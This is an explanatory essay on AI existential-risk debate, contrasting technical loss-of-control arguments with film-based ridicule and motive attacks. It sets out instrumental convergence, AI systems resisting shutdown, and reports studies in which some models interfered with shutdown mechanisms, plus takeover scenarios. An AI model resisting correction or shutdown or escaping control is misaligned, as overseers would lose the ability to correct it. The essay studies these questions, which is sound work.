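# How public debate about advanced AI risk shifts between technical and cultural framings

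## The technical claim and the replies it receives

Public debate about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) centers largely on the claim that people may build a system more capable than themselves and then be unable to correct it or switch it off. The researchers who defend this claim treat it as an engineering claim. They worry about *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. They worry more about misalignment in a *superintelligence*, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A misaligned superintelligence would pose an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

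Many replies compare the claim with a film, laugh at it, or ask what the speaker gains by making it, instead of addressing the claim itself. This pattern is old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" because they assumed that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it.

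### The loss-of-control argument

In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. It is hard to state a goal so that a machine pursuing it does what people actually want.
2. Very different goals give a capable system the same subgoals, such as staying in operation.
3. A capable system with a badly stated goal may therefore resist correction.
4. The more capable the system, the harder it is to reverse the original mistake.

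These steps accumulated over about sixty years. Wiener began from a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though he thought it clumsy in the endgame. He argued that a machine can escape its operators' control without being cleverer than they are, because it may act so fast that the damage is done before they understand what it is doing. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped. In another, a machine learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one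 they really desire.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, added the possibility of runaway growth in capability. Good's 1965 paper defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso. The paper opened by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, but Barrat found a 1998 biographical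 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction."

Neither Wiener nor Good explained why a machine would resist a person trying to switch it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) offered a reason borrowed from economics in *The basic AI drives*. Omohundro (2016) later reduced it to the example of a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play without power, then keeping the power on serves the goal. The same argument applies to gathering resources, making copies of itself, improving its algorithms and keeping its goal unchanged.

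In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. The thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, for example, but filing them avoids trouble that would block most of what they want. Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that second thesis were false, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what people meant and adopt that as its aim.

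Popular summaries tend to omit the limits in Bostrom's version. The case for self-preservation requires a goal that extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself also has strong reason to preserve its goal but may have very little reason to preserve any particular machine.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticized how the AI field defined success. Researchers had long called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could achieve its objectives, which people supplied. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said that this "works when machines are stupid," because people can reset the machine and fix the objective. If a machine more intelligent than humans had the wrong objective, he argued, the result would be something like a chess match that people would lose. Engineers could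 then no longer rely on the ordinary remedy of building something, watching it fail and repairing it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper by philosophers, reconstructs the argument in nearly the same order, but places Good's intelligence explosion before the attempt at correction. The final step, in which humans find it virtually impossible to regain control, depends on the assumption that the system is already superintelligent, whereas Wiener's bottle factory example does not. A person may therefore accept that goals are hard to specify, and even that some systems will resist shutdown, and still doubt that any of this ends in catastrophe.

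### Where the films differ, and where they do not

In the stock film plot, by contrast, a computer or a population of robots becomes conscious, resents its makers, and fights them with metal soldiers in a war the humans have some chance of winning. Much of this plot already appeared in the 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot."

Four elements of that plot are missing from the technical claim, and the most important is malice. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, used the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" and argued that people are in danger because they need scarce resources that a machine might use for something else. The claim doesn't require consciousness either, since the chess robot's preference for staying on follows from its goal whether or not it feels anything. Russell, writing in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart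 Robots?* (2016), called Hollywood's theory of "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" just silly. Humanoid bodies are optional, because a system could do its damage through networks, software vulnerabilities or persuasion. The claim also lacks the long war that a film needs, because an opponent much more capable than humanity would win without a real contest.

The technical and fictional versions both end with people losing control of something they built, and they often share a mechanism too. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defense computer built to prevent war does so by taking over the world. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew once their willingness to disconnect it seems to endanger the mission. In both films, the machine pursues its purpose further than its makers intended, and in *2001* it also resists being switched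 off. Wiener used older stories to make the same point, including the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw," in which a talisman grants wishes literally and ruins the people who make them. A listener who hears the technical claim and thinks of HAL has noticed a real similarity, but would be mistaken to assume that the claim includes the rest of the genre.

Part of the resemblance arose because the people involved knew each other's work, and sometimes each other. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) records that Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to give the director Stanley Kubrick scientific advice for *2001*. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* (2009) also reports that Kubrick consulted Good on the film, but gives no date or place. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, then used the names of Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to explain how HAL could think,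 according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Good had remarked in his 1965 paper that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, a line quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), suspected that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the idea's concrete impact.

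Technical work still borrows from fiction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper on how trained agents can come to value the wrong things, lists Clarke's 1968 novel first among its references for the worry that AI systems may resist shutdown. The citation credits the novel as an early statement of the worry rather than as evidence for it, and the paper supplies a separate argument. The idea also predates HAL. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes Turing in 1951 on keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments."

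### Technical and cultural framing

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects what it is about, what causes it and who may speak on it. *Technical framing* treats a claim about AI risk as a claim about how systems are built and trained and how they behave, to be settled by argument and evidence. *Cultural framing* approaches the same claim through fiction, ridicule, or the identity and motives of the people who make it. Someone who builds or tests such systems is the natural person to consult under the technical frame, but a film critic or a sociologist of Silicon Valley is just as qualified to comment under the cultural one.

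A single document can contain both the technical and the cultural framing. In 2014 the publisher Taylor & Francis announced an article by Omohundro on safe autonomous systems with a press release titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, carried by the news service Cision. The release opens with a warning that a beaten chess computer "could be a very sore loser" and compares the article to the plot of a *Terminator* film. It then accurately quotes Omohundro as saying that a future without power is one in which the robot wins no games, and that it is easy to write simple goals that cause harm. The release preserved the article's reasoning, but a journalist skimming the first lines would have come away with the idea of an angry robot, although anger plays no part in that reasoning.

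A reply matters if, were it true, it would make the claim less likely. Labeling the reply "technical" or "cultural" doesn't show whether it is a good argument, because engineers can be wrong about engineering and a remark about a speaker's motives is sometimes relevant.

### One sentence and four replies

The sentence *a system given a fixed goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown* is close to something Russell said in the Future of Life Institute interview, and it is short enough to test.

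A system's "reason" to continue need not be psychological. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the condition as V(continue | h) > V(stop | h), meaning that the system's criterion assigns a higher value to continuing than to stopping, given the situation so far (h). The inequality can fail if the task is complete, another system is ready to take over, or the criterion itself gives weight to authorized interruption. Omohundro conceded from the start that some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, are exceptions to the argument.

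In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) bases a proposal on that exception. Developers would make shutdown the system's primary goal, give it useful work as a secondary goal, and put shutdown just out of its reach. If the system were more powerful than expected, it would use the extra power to switch itself off. This could still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that earns credit for each step toward shutdown, comes to value the credit itself, and stays on to collect more.

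A different objection is to the word "fixed." Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner knows which case holds and presses the switch only in the bad one, the average is 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the owner able to use the switch. This is the idea behind Russell's own remedy, described in the Scientific American article, of building machines that are uncertain about what people want. The advantage depends on the owner judging correctly, and it disappears once the robot is certain of the plan's value to its owner.

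Other replies dispute the inference from an agent's goal to its behavior. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. The program compares board positions, and being unplugged is not one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the whole set. For example, if an assistant aims both to finish a report and to obey its operator, staying on after being told to shut down serves the first goal but violates the second.

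Objections of this kind defeat the sentence as a warning only if they hold for the systems people actually build. The chess objection holds for a chess program, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that can read files and run commands, because the agent may be able to act on its own shutdown mechanism. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) put leading models in environments with an explicit shutdown mechanism and an unfinished task, and that some of the models interfered with the mechanism. This shows that the behavior can occur, but not that the models had survival as a goal, since a system may disable a shutdown script simply because the script would keep it from finishing its task. That explanation does not weaken the warning, because it is roughly what *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*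 (2026) and the older papers describe.

A separate dispute concerns how much follows from this. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's 2014 contention that instrumental convergence makes existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of building a superintelligence. One can reject that contention and still accept the sentence about shutdown.

**A science-fiction reply.** Some people reply that the technical claim is the plot of *2001*. This would count against the claim only if it depended on something true only in the film, such as a computer with feelings, or if its defenders had no grounds beyond the film. Neither is the case, because the inequality mentions no feelings and anyone can check it without having seen the film. The reply does have force against a speaker who offers the vividness of a scenario as proof. It may also point to a real gap if the speaker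 has borrowed an unexplained step from the story, such as the machine taking control of weapons.

Russell reports that some AI researchers, whom his book does not name, ridiculed the claim by comparing AI to horses. Horses have superhuman strength, they argued, and nobody asks for proof that horses are safe, so nobody need ask for proof that AI is safe. This assumes that an AI's superhuman intelligence is no more dangerous to its owner than a horse's superhuman strength. If that were true, it would be a serious objection to the final step of the loss-of-control argument, though it would not affect the sentence about shutdown. Other ridicule contains less of an argument. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Russell quotes, remembered the usual response around 2007 as "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots." That would count against the argument only if respectable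 people disbelieved it because they had examined it. It was also historically false, since Turing, Wiener and Good had all raised the danger decades earlier.

Angry replies can still make technical points. Omohundro describes audience members standing up, red in the face, and shouting at early lectures on the subject. Some such critics raised technical objections that deserve technical answers, for example that the logic "only applies to evolved systems." Omohundro replies that the logic also applies to companies and committees, which did not evolve as animals did.

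One reply questions the motives of people who warn about existential risk. In June 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru described talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. Even if she is entirely right about those people, that does not change whether the claim about shutdown is true, because the claim rests on a short derivation that a reader can check without trusting anyone. Motive would matter if the claim rested on testimony, such as a company's word that an unreleased model had resisted shutdown in a private test. It would also matter to a different claim, that public attention to the shutdown claim does harm by drawing effort away from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues examine that claim about harm and find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge in AI investment.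 They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

### Cultural framing on the side of caution

Advocates of caution also use cultural framing. Russell's best-known line, that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last," comes from a 2013 talk to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. In a later talk, he illustrated the same theme with an imaginary email from an alien civilization announcing that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. The claim about the biggest event reached a mass readership in April 2014, when the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. The article was a review of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp's character uploads his mind to a supercomputer. The scientists used the review to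 present their argument to the public, although they objected to hearing it treated as a movie.

Apocalyptic phrasing is common in this literature. The subtitle of Barrat's book is *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, and Good compared humanity to lemmings in a 1998 note. Some of the writing also uses ridicule. Omohundro mentions a nine-year-old nephew who has no trouble with the chess-robot argument, then the "very smart people" who keep disputing it.

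Both sides also attack each other's motives. Russell rightly objects when critics try to refute a message by "delegitimizing the messengers." In the same chapter, Russell says tribalism, an instinct to defend their field, explains why AI researchers suddenly doubt that human-level AI is possible. This explanation may be accurate, but it has the same flaw as the replies Russell objects to, because researchers who reached their doubts for tribal reasons could still be right. Russell answers them in the other half of the chapter, by going through the objections and explaining what is wrong with each.

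## Why risk claims invite dismissal, and when dismissal is sound

Tribalism is only one explanation for why people dismiss the loss-of-control argument. Psychologists, sociologists and people who worry about AI have proposed others, most of which don't require anyone to be dishonest. But explaining why someone dismissed a claim doesn't show that they were wrong to dismiss it. For example, people are right to quickly dismiss claims that someone has built a perpetual motion machine.

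### The feeling that something is absurd

People tend to judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles that category. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches of individuals from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. Some were told that 70 percent of the group were engineers, others that 30 percent were. This difference should have changed the odds by a factor of 5.44, but both sets of people gave practically the same answers. They used the percentages correctly when they had no sketch, but stopped doing so when given even an uninformative one.

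In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, proposed that the feeling of absurdity is the mirror image of this shortcut. He suggested that the less a thing resembles what people expect, the less probable they judge it. His examples included thinking machines, water flowing upward and the dead coming back to life. He also suspected that people react more strongly when the oddity would ruin a plan or hints at cheating. Someone who reports seeing a little blue man in the street gets a milder response than someone who promises that the man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for a wallet. Warnings about AI often come with a request for money, regulation or a pause, so on this view they are likely to get the harsher response.

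Rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd usually works, as with a claim that an object will fall upward. It fails when someone knows the underlying laws well enough to calculate that a helium balloon will rise, or when people ignore good abstract evidence because its conclusion sounds wrong. Yudkowsky thought it also fails for most technology forecasts, because what seems normal changes over fifty years. In a 1913 fraud case against the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, the accusers called it "absurd" to say that a human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years.

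If Yudkowsky's explanation applies to claims about AI risk, dismissal should fade as thinking machines become familiar, even if nobody improves the argument. People who have worked through the argument's steps should also dismiss the claim less often than people who have heard only the conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts, which fits the second prediction. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. It would count against Yudkowsky's explanation if dismissive people could name the exact step they reject just as often as everyone else.

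Yudkowsky also made the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, crying "Absurd!" has done worse than "maximum entropy," which here means spreading one's probability evenly over the possibilities. A commenter objected that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that had actually happened. The commenter also remembered a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come close.

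The commenter's argument seems stronger. Another commenter supposed that "absurd" means a 1 percent chance. The logarithmic score, a standard rule for grading forecasts, heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to something that happens. Under this rule, someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction 1 percent does worse than someone who gives each of them 50 percent only if more than about 15 percent come true, which would be a remarkable success rate for absurd ideas. Overconfidence still worsens the score. If 10 percent of the predictions come true, a forecaster does clearly better by saying 10 percent than by saying 1. Absurdity is therefore some evidence against a claim, but too weak to settle the matter when other evidence exists.

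### Films as the nearest precedent

*Judgment under Uncertainty* also introduced availability, the habit of judging how common or plausible something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) collected evidence that this habit distorts how people judge danger. People in one study judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although diseases killed about 16 times as many. People on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Humanity has never experienced its own extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate that risk too.

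People compare advanced AI to fiction because they remember no real precedent. The international relations scholar Daniel Drezner argued this in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, a reply to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had complained that half the AI safety community seemed to be people who "saw Terminator too many times." Drezner wrote that real comparisons are sparse, and that the best he could find was "gain-of-function" research in biotechnology. Experts therefore use fiction just as the public does. The investor Ian Hogarth, for example, used *Jurassic Park* when he warned about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*.

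If Drezner is right that people cite films because real precedents are scarce, both worried and scornful people should cite them, and should do so less as real incidents provide other examples. If only scornful people cited films, a shortage of precedents would be a poor explanation. So far, worried people cite them too. Hawking, Russell and others used the film *Transcendence* as the starting point for a 2014 article in which they warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction," according to the version quoted on a University of Nottingham blog.

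Availability alone doesn't explain the dismissal, because films that make an AI takeover easy to picture should also make it seem more plausible. Yudkowsky offered an explanation in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time, he wrote, the first thing he heard when he raised the subject was a mention of *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His listeners didn't believe the films, but they treated them as historical cases, citing the nuclear war in *The Terminator* much as they might cite the fall of a medieval city-state. The films also turned the conversation toward who would win a war between humans and robots, and gave it "a general atmosphere of entertainment."

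That atmosphere could turn an easily imagined danger into one that people don't take seriously. The available images are also rather uniform. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a study of 134 highly rated science-fiction films in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanoid shape. An experimenter could test Yudkowsky's account by explaining the argument to some people with a film reference and to others without one. If both groups then asked the same questions, he would be wrong that films set the agenda.

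AI researchers use the same films to describe what they aren't worried about. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. One respondent feared what people would do with AI and explicitly did not fear a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario." Another complained that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie."

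### Protecting the field's standing

Researchers have professional reasons to avoid being associated with science-fiction films about AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, noted that existential risk from AI first became popular "as a science-fiction trope," and that sensational media coverage had deterred some academics from the topic.

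The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists handle threats of this kind to their reputation. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he used the term *boundary-work* for how scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark some other activity as non-science. They do this to expand into a rival's territory, to exclude rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur," and to keep outsiders from controlling their work. The characteristics they choose change with the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering.

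The closest parallel to AI risk in Gieryn's paper is the fight over phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull, in early 19th-century Edinburgh. Anatomists complained that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions, that their theories were too vague to refute, and that they appealed to the public instead of to experts. The phrenologist George Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt and couldn't judge fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. Most of these accusations and replies also appear in the debate about AI. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The anatomists had a professional interest in keeping phrenology out, and they were also right to reject it, although physiological psychology later absorbed a few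 of its ideas.

People now draw similar boundaries around AI. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* (2025), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation rather than science, and that claims about existential risk are of this kind. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, describes the prominent people who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018 as undeniably expert in other fields but "questionable" in their knowledge of AI. Academics also draw boundaries to exclude exaggerated claims about what AI can do. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* asks them to return to the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include disinterestedness and organized skepticism, to safeguard "our academic legitimacy."

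If boundary-work explains the dismissal of AI risk, critics should change their standard for calling something unscientific depending on the target. Falsifiability is a good standard to examine, because a forecast that people will keep control of a superintelligence is about as hard to check in advance as a forecast that they will lose it. A critic applying the standard consistently would reject both forecasts, so one who calls only the second unscientific is probably doing boundary-work. Evidence that researchers were just as scornful in private would also count against the explanation, since Gieryn was describing how scientists present themselves to the public and to politicians.

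Gieryn warned against assuming bad faith in this. Tyndall could call science both practical and pure because it is both. When AI researchers say that their field studies measurable systems and leaves speculation to others, they may likewise be choosing a description that is both true and convenient.

### When resemblance to a story is a fair complaint

The loss-of-control argument doesn't rest on any film, so its resemblance to one can't refute it. A work of fiction is at most weak evidence of what its author expects. Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel seemed unimpressive for someone so technologically advanced because he had lost most of his hardware. He realized that he could properly cite only Vinge's choice to write the character that way, which may have had nothing to do with forecasting.

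The comparison is stronger against a speaker who relies on a vivid scenario, because a storyteller has to commit to details, and every added detail makes the whole less probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states the rule that the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A alone.

Adding details to a prediction can't make it more probable, but people often judge as if it could. *Conjunction Fallacy*, by Yudkowsky, describes two examples. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. In a separate study, business students bound for Bangkok would pay an average of $13.90 to insure the round-trip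 flight against terrorism, but only $7.44 to insure the entire trip. Yudkowsky advises readers to count the details a favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

If a hypothetical AI catastrophe scenario requires five events in sequence, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 33 percent chance. A critic who says "that's a movie plot" about a scenario with a named company, a date and a method of attack may be making this point, and it is a good one. It also applies to the four-step loss-of-control argument, which needs all four of its steps to hold.

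A less specific claim is more likely to be true because it can come true in more ways. If there were seven independent ways to lose control of AI, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 52 percent, and people tend to underestimate totals of this kind. Reassurances can also depend on too many conditions. If someone says that AI is safe because tests will catch any dangerous system and every company will then agree not to release it, the argument fails if either prediction is wrong.

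In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such weaknesses in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They borrow the phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for starting an argument with "if this were possible" and soon discussing the consequences as though the condition had been met. A considerable proportion of the papers also tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. In one, the AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality." Comparing that paper with a film is fair, because its argument depends on an inner state that films add and that Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need.

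Bareis and colleagues go further, arguing that such futures cannot be proven or disproven, only judged for plausibility. This claim is too strong for the argument as a whole, because researchers have tested at least the step about resisting shutdown on real models since the paper's literature search ended in September 2024.

A single critique can mix fair and unfair complaints. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls the prose of many science-fiction authors turgid and kitschy, which has no bearing on AI. He also sees no reason why software built to pursue a set goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This objection is technical, but it misses Bostrom's argument, in which the software keeps its original goal and seeks domination as a means to it. Grba's complaint that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge does address something the argument depends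 on. But Bostrom discusses possible routes, so the disagreement is over whether any of them is convincing.

### Ridicule as a low prior

Yann LeCun, while chief scientist at Meta, called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous," and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time," according to an article reposted by The Living Library. Read charitably, such remarks express a low *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. A low prior is reasonable. Nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim, and predictions of the end of the world have a poor record.

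A skeptic who starts with a low prior still has to revise it in light of evidence. Suppose the skeptic puts the chance of a serious danger at 1 percent, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The estimate should rise to about 9 percent. Andreessen's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof is a loose version of the same arithmetic, since moving from 1 percent to even odds takes evidence 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. The principle sets a high standard of evidence, but doesn't show that the standard can't be met. The 1 percent starting estimate already accounts for how implausible the claim seems, so that implausibility isn't a further reason to dismiss it.

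Some ridicule contains a claim that others can check. In the same article, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, compares the warnings to ghost stories and says there is no more evidence for them than there was in 1950. The shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues have made her claim about the evidence harder to defend.

It is harder to say how long a person should consider a strange claim before dismissing it. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander imagines a man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to consider further. Everyone has to stop somewhere, but this man stops too early. Alexander rejects relying on other people to correct such mistakes, which he compares to telling a child with a math question to ask a grown-up. Yudkowsky's cases suggest a partial rule, that dismissing a claim as absurd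 is reasonable when there is nothing better to go on, but much less reasonable once somebody has offered an argument whose steps a listener can check.

### Motives and testimony

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Someone who began to worry about AI after seeing *The Terminator* at twelve may still be right. When this reasoning attacks the speaker personally, it is usually called *ad hominem*. The catalog *Fallacious Arguments* illustrates it with a mock proof that machines don't think because Turing, who believed they do, was homosexual.

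The source of a claim matters when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener starts with a 10 percent probability that the risk from AI is large, and that a careful speaker has a 60 percent chance of giving a warning if the risk is large and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the risk is large in 100. The speaker gives a warning in 60 of those dangerous worlds and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. Because 60 of the 150 worlds with a warning are dangerous, a listener who hears the warning should raise the probability to 40 percent.

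Now suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.6 whether or not the danger is real. The warning then comes in 60 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones, so the probability of danger after hearing it is 60 out of 600, or 10 percent, the same as before. The warning is therefore evidence of neither danger nor safety. People sometimes wrongly imply that such a warning is evidence of safety when they say that a company "would say that."

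| Speaker | Chance of warning if the risk is large | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Warns regardless of the facts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Gains from warning, but responds somewhat to the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% |

Whether a dismissal is sound depends on how much the facts influence the speaker's behavior. Finding a motive doesn't settle that, and a motive can even make a warning more credible, because a warning that goes against the speaker's interests is unusually strong evidence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, may belong nearer to the bottom row than to the second.

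The number of people warning about a risk matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently. If one careful speaker raises a listener's probability from 10 to 40 percent, an equally careful second speaker who reached the same view independently would raise it to 80. If the second is repeating the first, it stays at 40. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks in the AI safety community and a risk of intellectual monoculture. A hundred signatures from such a community may be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments. The same applies to skeptics who all learned their doubts in one field.

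None of this affects an argument that the listener can check, such as the one about shutdown. But people with an interest choose which arguments to present, so a speaker's profits are still a reason to look for arguments the speaker left out.

### Motives on the skeptical side

Citing boundary-work to discredit a critic is an argument about motive, like Russell's appeal to tribalism. Skeptics can have financial interests as well as professional ones. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a December 1953 meeting at which cigarette executives decided to call for more research instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. It says experts from Meta and YouTube recently argued in court that the evidence against their products was too weak, and it treats warnings of existential risk as a newer strategy for AI companies. If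 both charges are fair, a technology company may have reasons to exaggerate one danger and downplay another, and an observer who knows only that the company has interests can't tell which way to correct for them.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. The listener again starts with a 10 percent probability that the risk is large. Reassurance from a careful speaker, who would give it with probability 0.9 if the risk is small and 0.3 if it is large, lowers that figure to about 3.6 percent. Reassurance from a speaker who would give it with probability 0.9 in either case leaves the figure at 10 percent.

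Andreessen invests in technology companies, so a listener might reasonably give little weight to his mere assertion that the danger is imaginary. But he also argues that the people who warn of it contradict themselves, because they imagine a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course. His investments have no bearing on whether that is a contradiction. It isn't one if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, since a very capable system could then pursue a badly stated goal. A reader who rejects the thesis has a good reason to side with Andreessen.

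O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They also point out that an organization focused on existential risk ran a rival survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. That alone is only a reason to read the questionnaire closely. They did, and their more serious criticism is that asking researchers for a probability of human extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty.

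O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3 percent of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, and they present this as a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers. But the survey asked for only one worry, so someone who named misinformation might still think the chance of extinction is far too high.

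## Recorded exchanges between scientists and public intellectuals

An earlier public dispute over the loss-of-control argument began in 2014 with a remark about demons and also centered on a one-question poll. Three later disputes left similarly full written records: a 2019 Facebook thread, a long quarrel over a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Pinker's exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. Readers can see in each record who first stopped discussing machines and whether anyone returned to the subject.

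### Demons, Mars and a poll, 2014 to 2016

In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." That October, answering a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight. His remark that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" was the one that was widely repeated. He compared the situation to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong.

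The first departure from the technical claim therefore came from someone urging caution. Musk's image of summoning a demon keeps part of Bostrom's argument, since the summoner wrongly believes he can control it. But a demon is malicious before anyone summons it, and the technical claim doesn't depend on malice. Musk also gave listeners no reason for the loss of control that they could examine.

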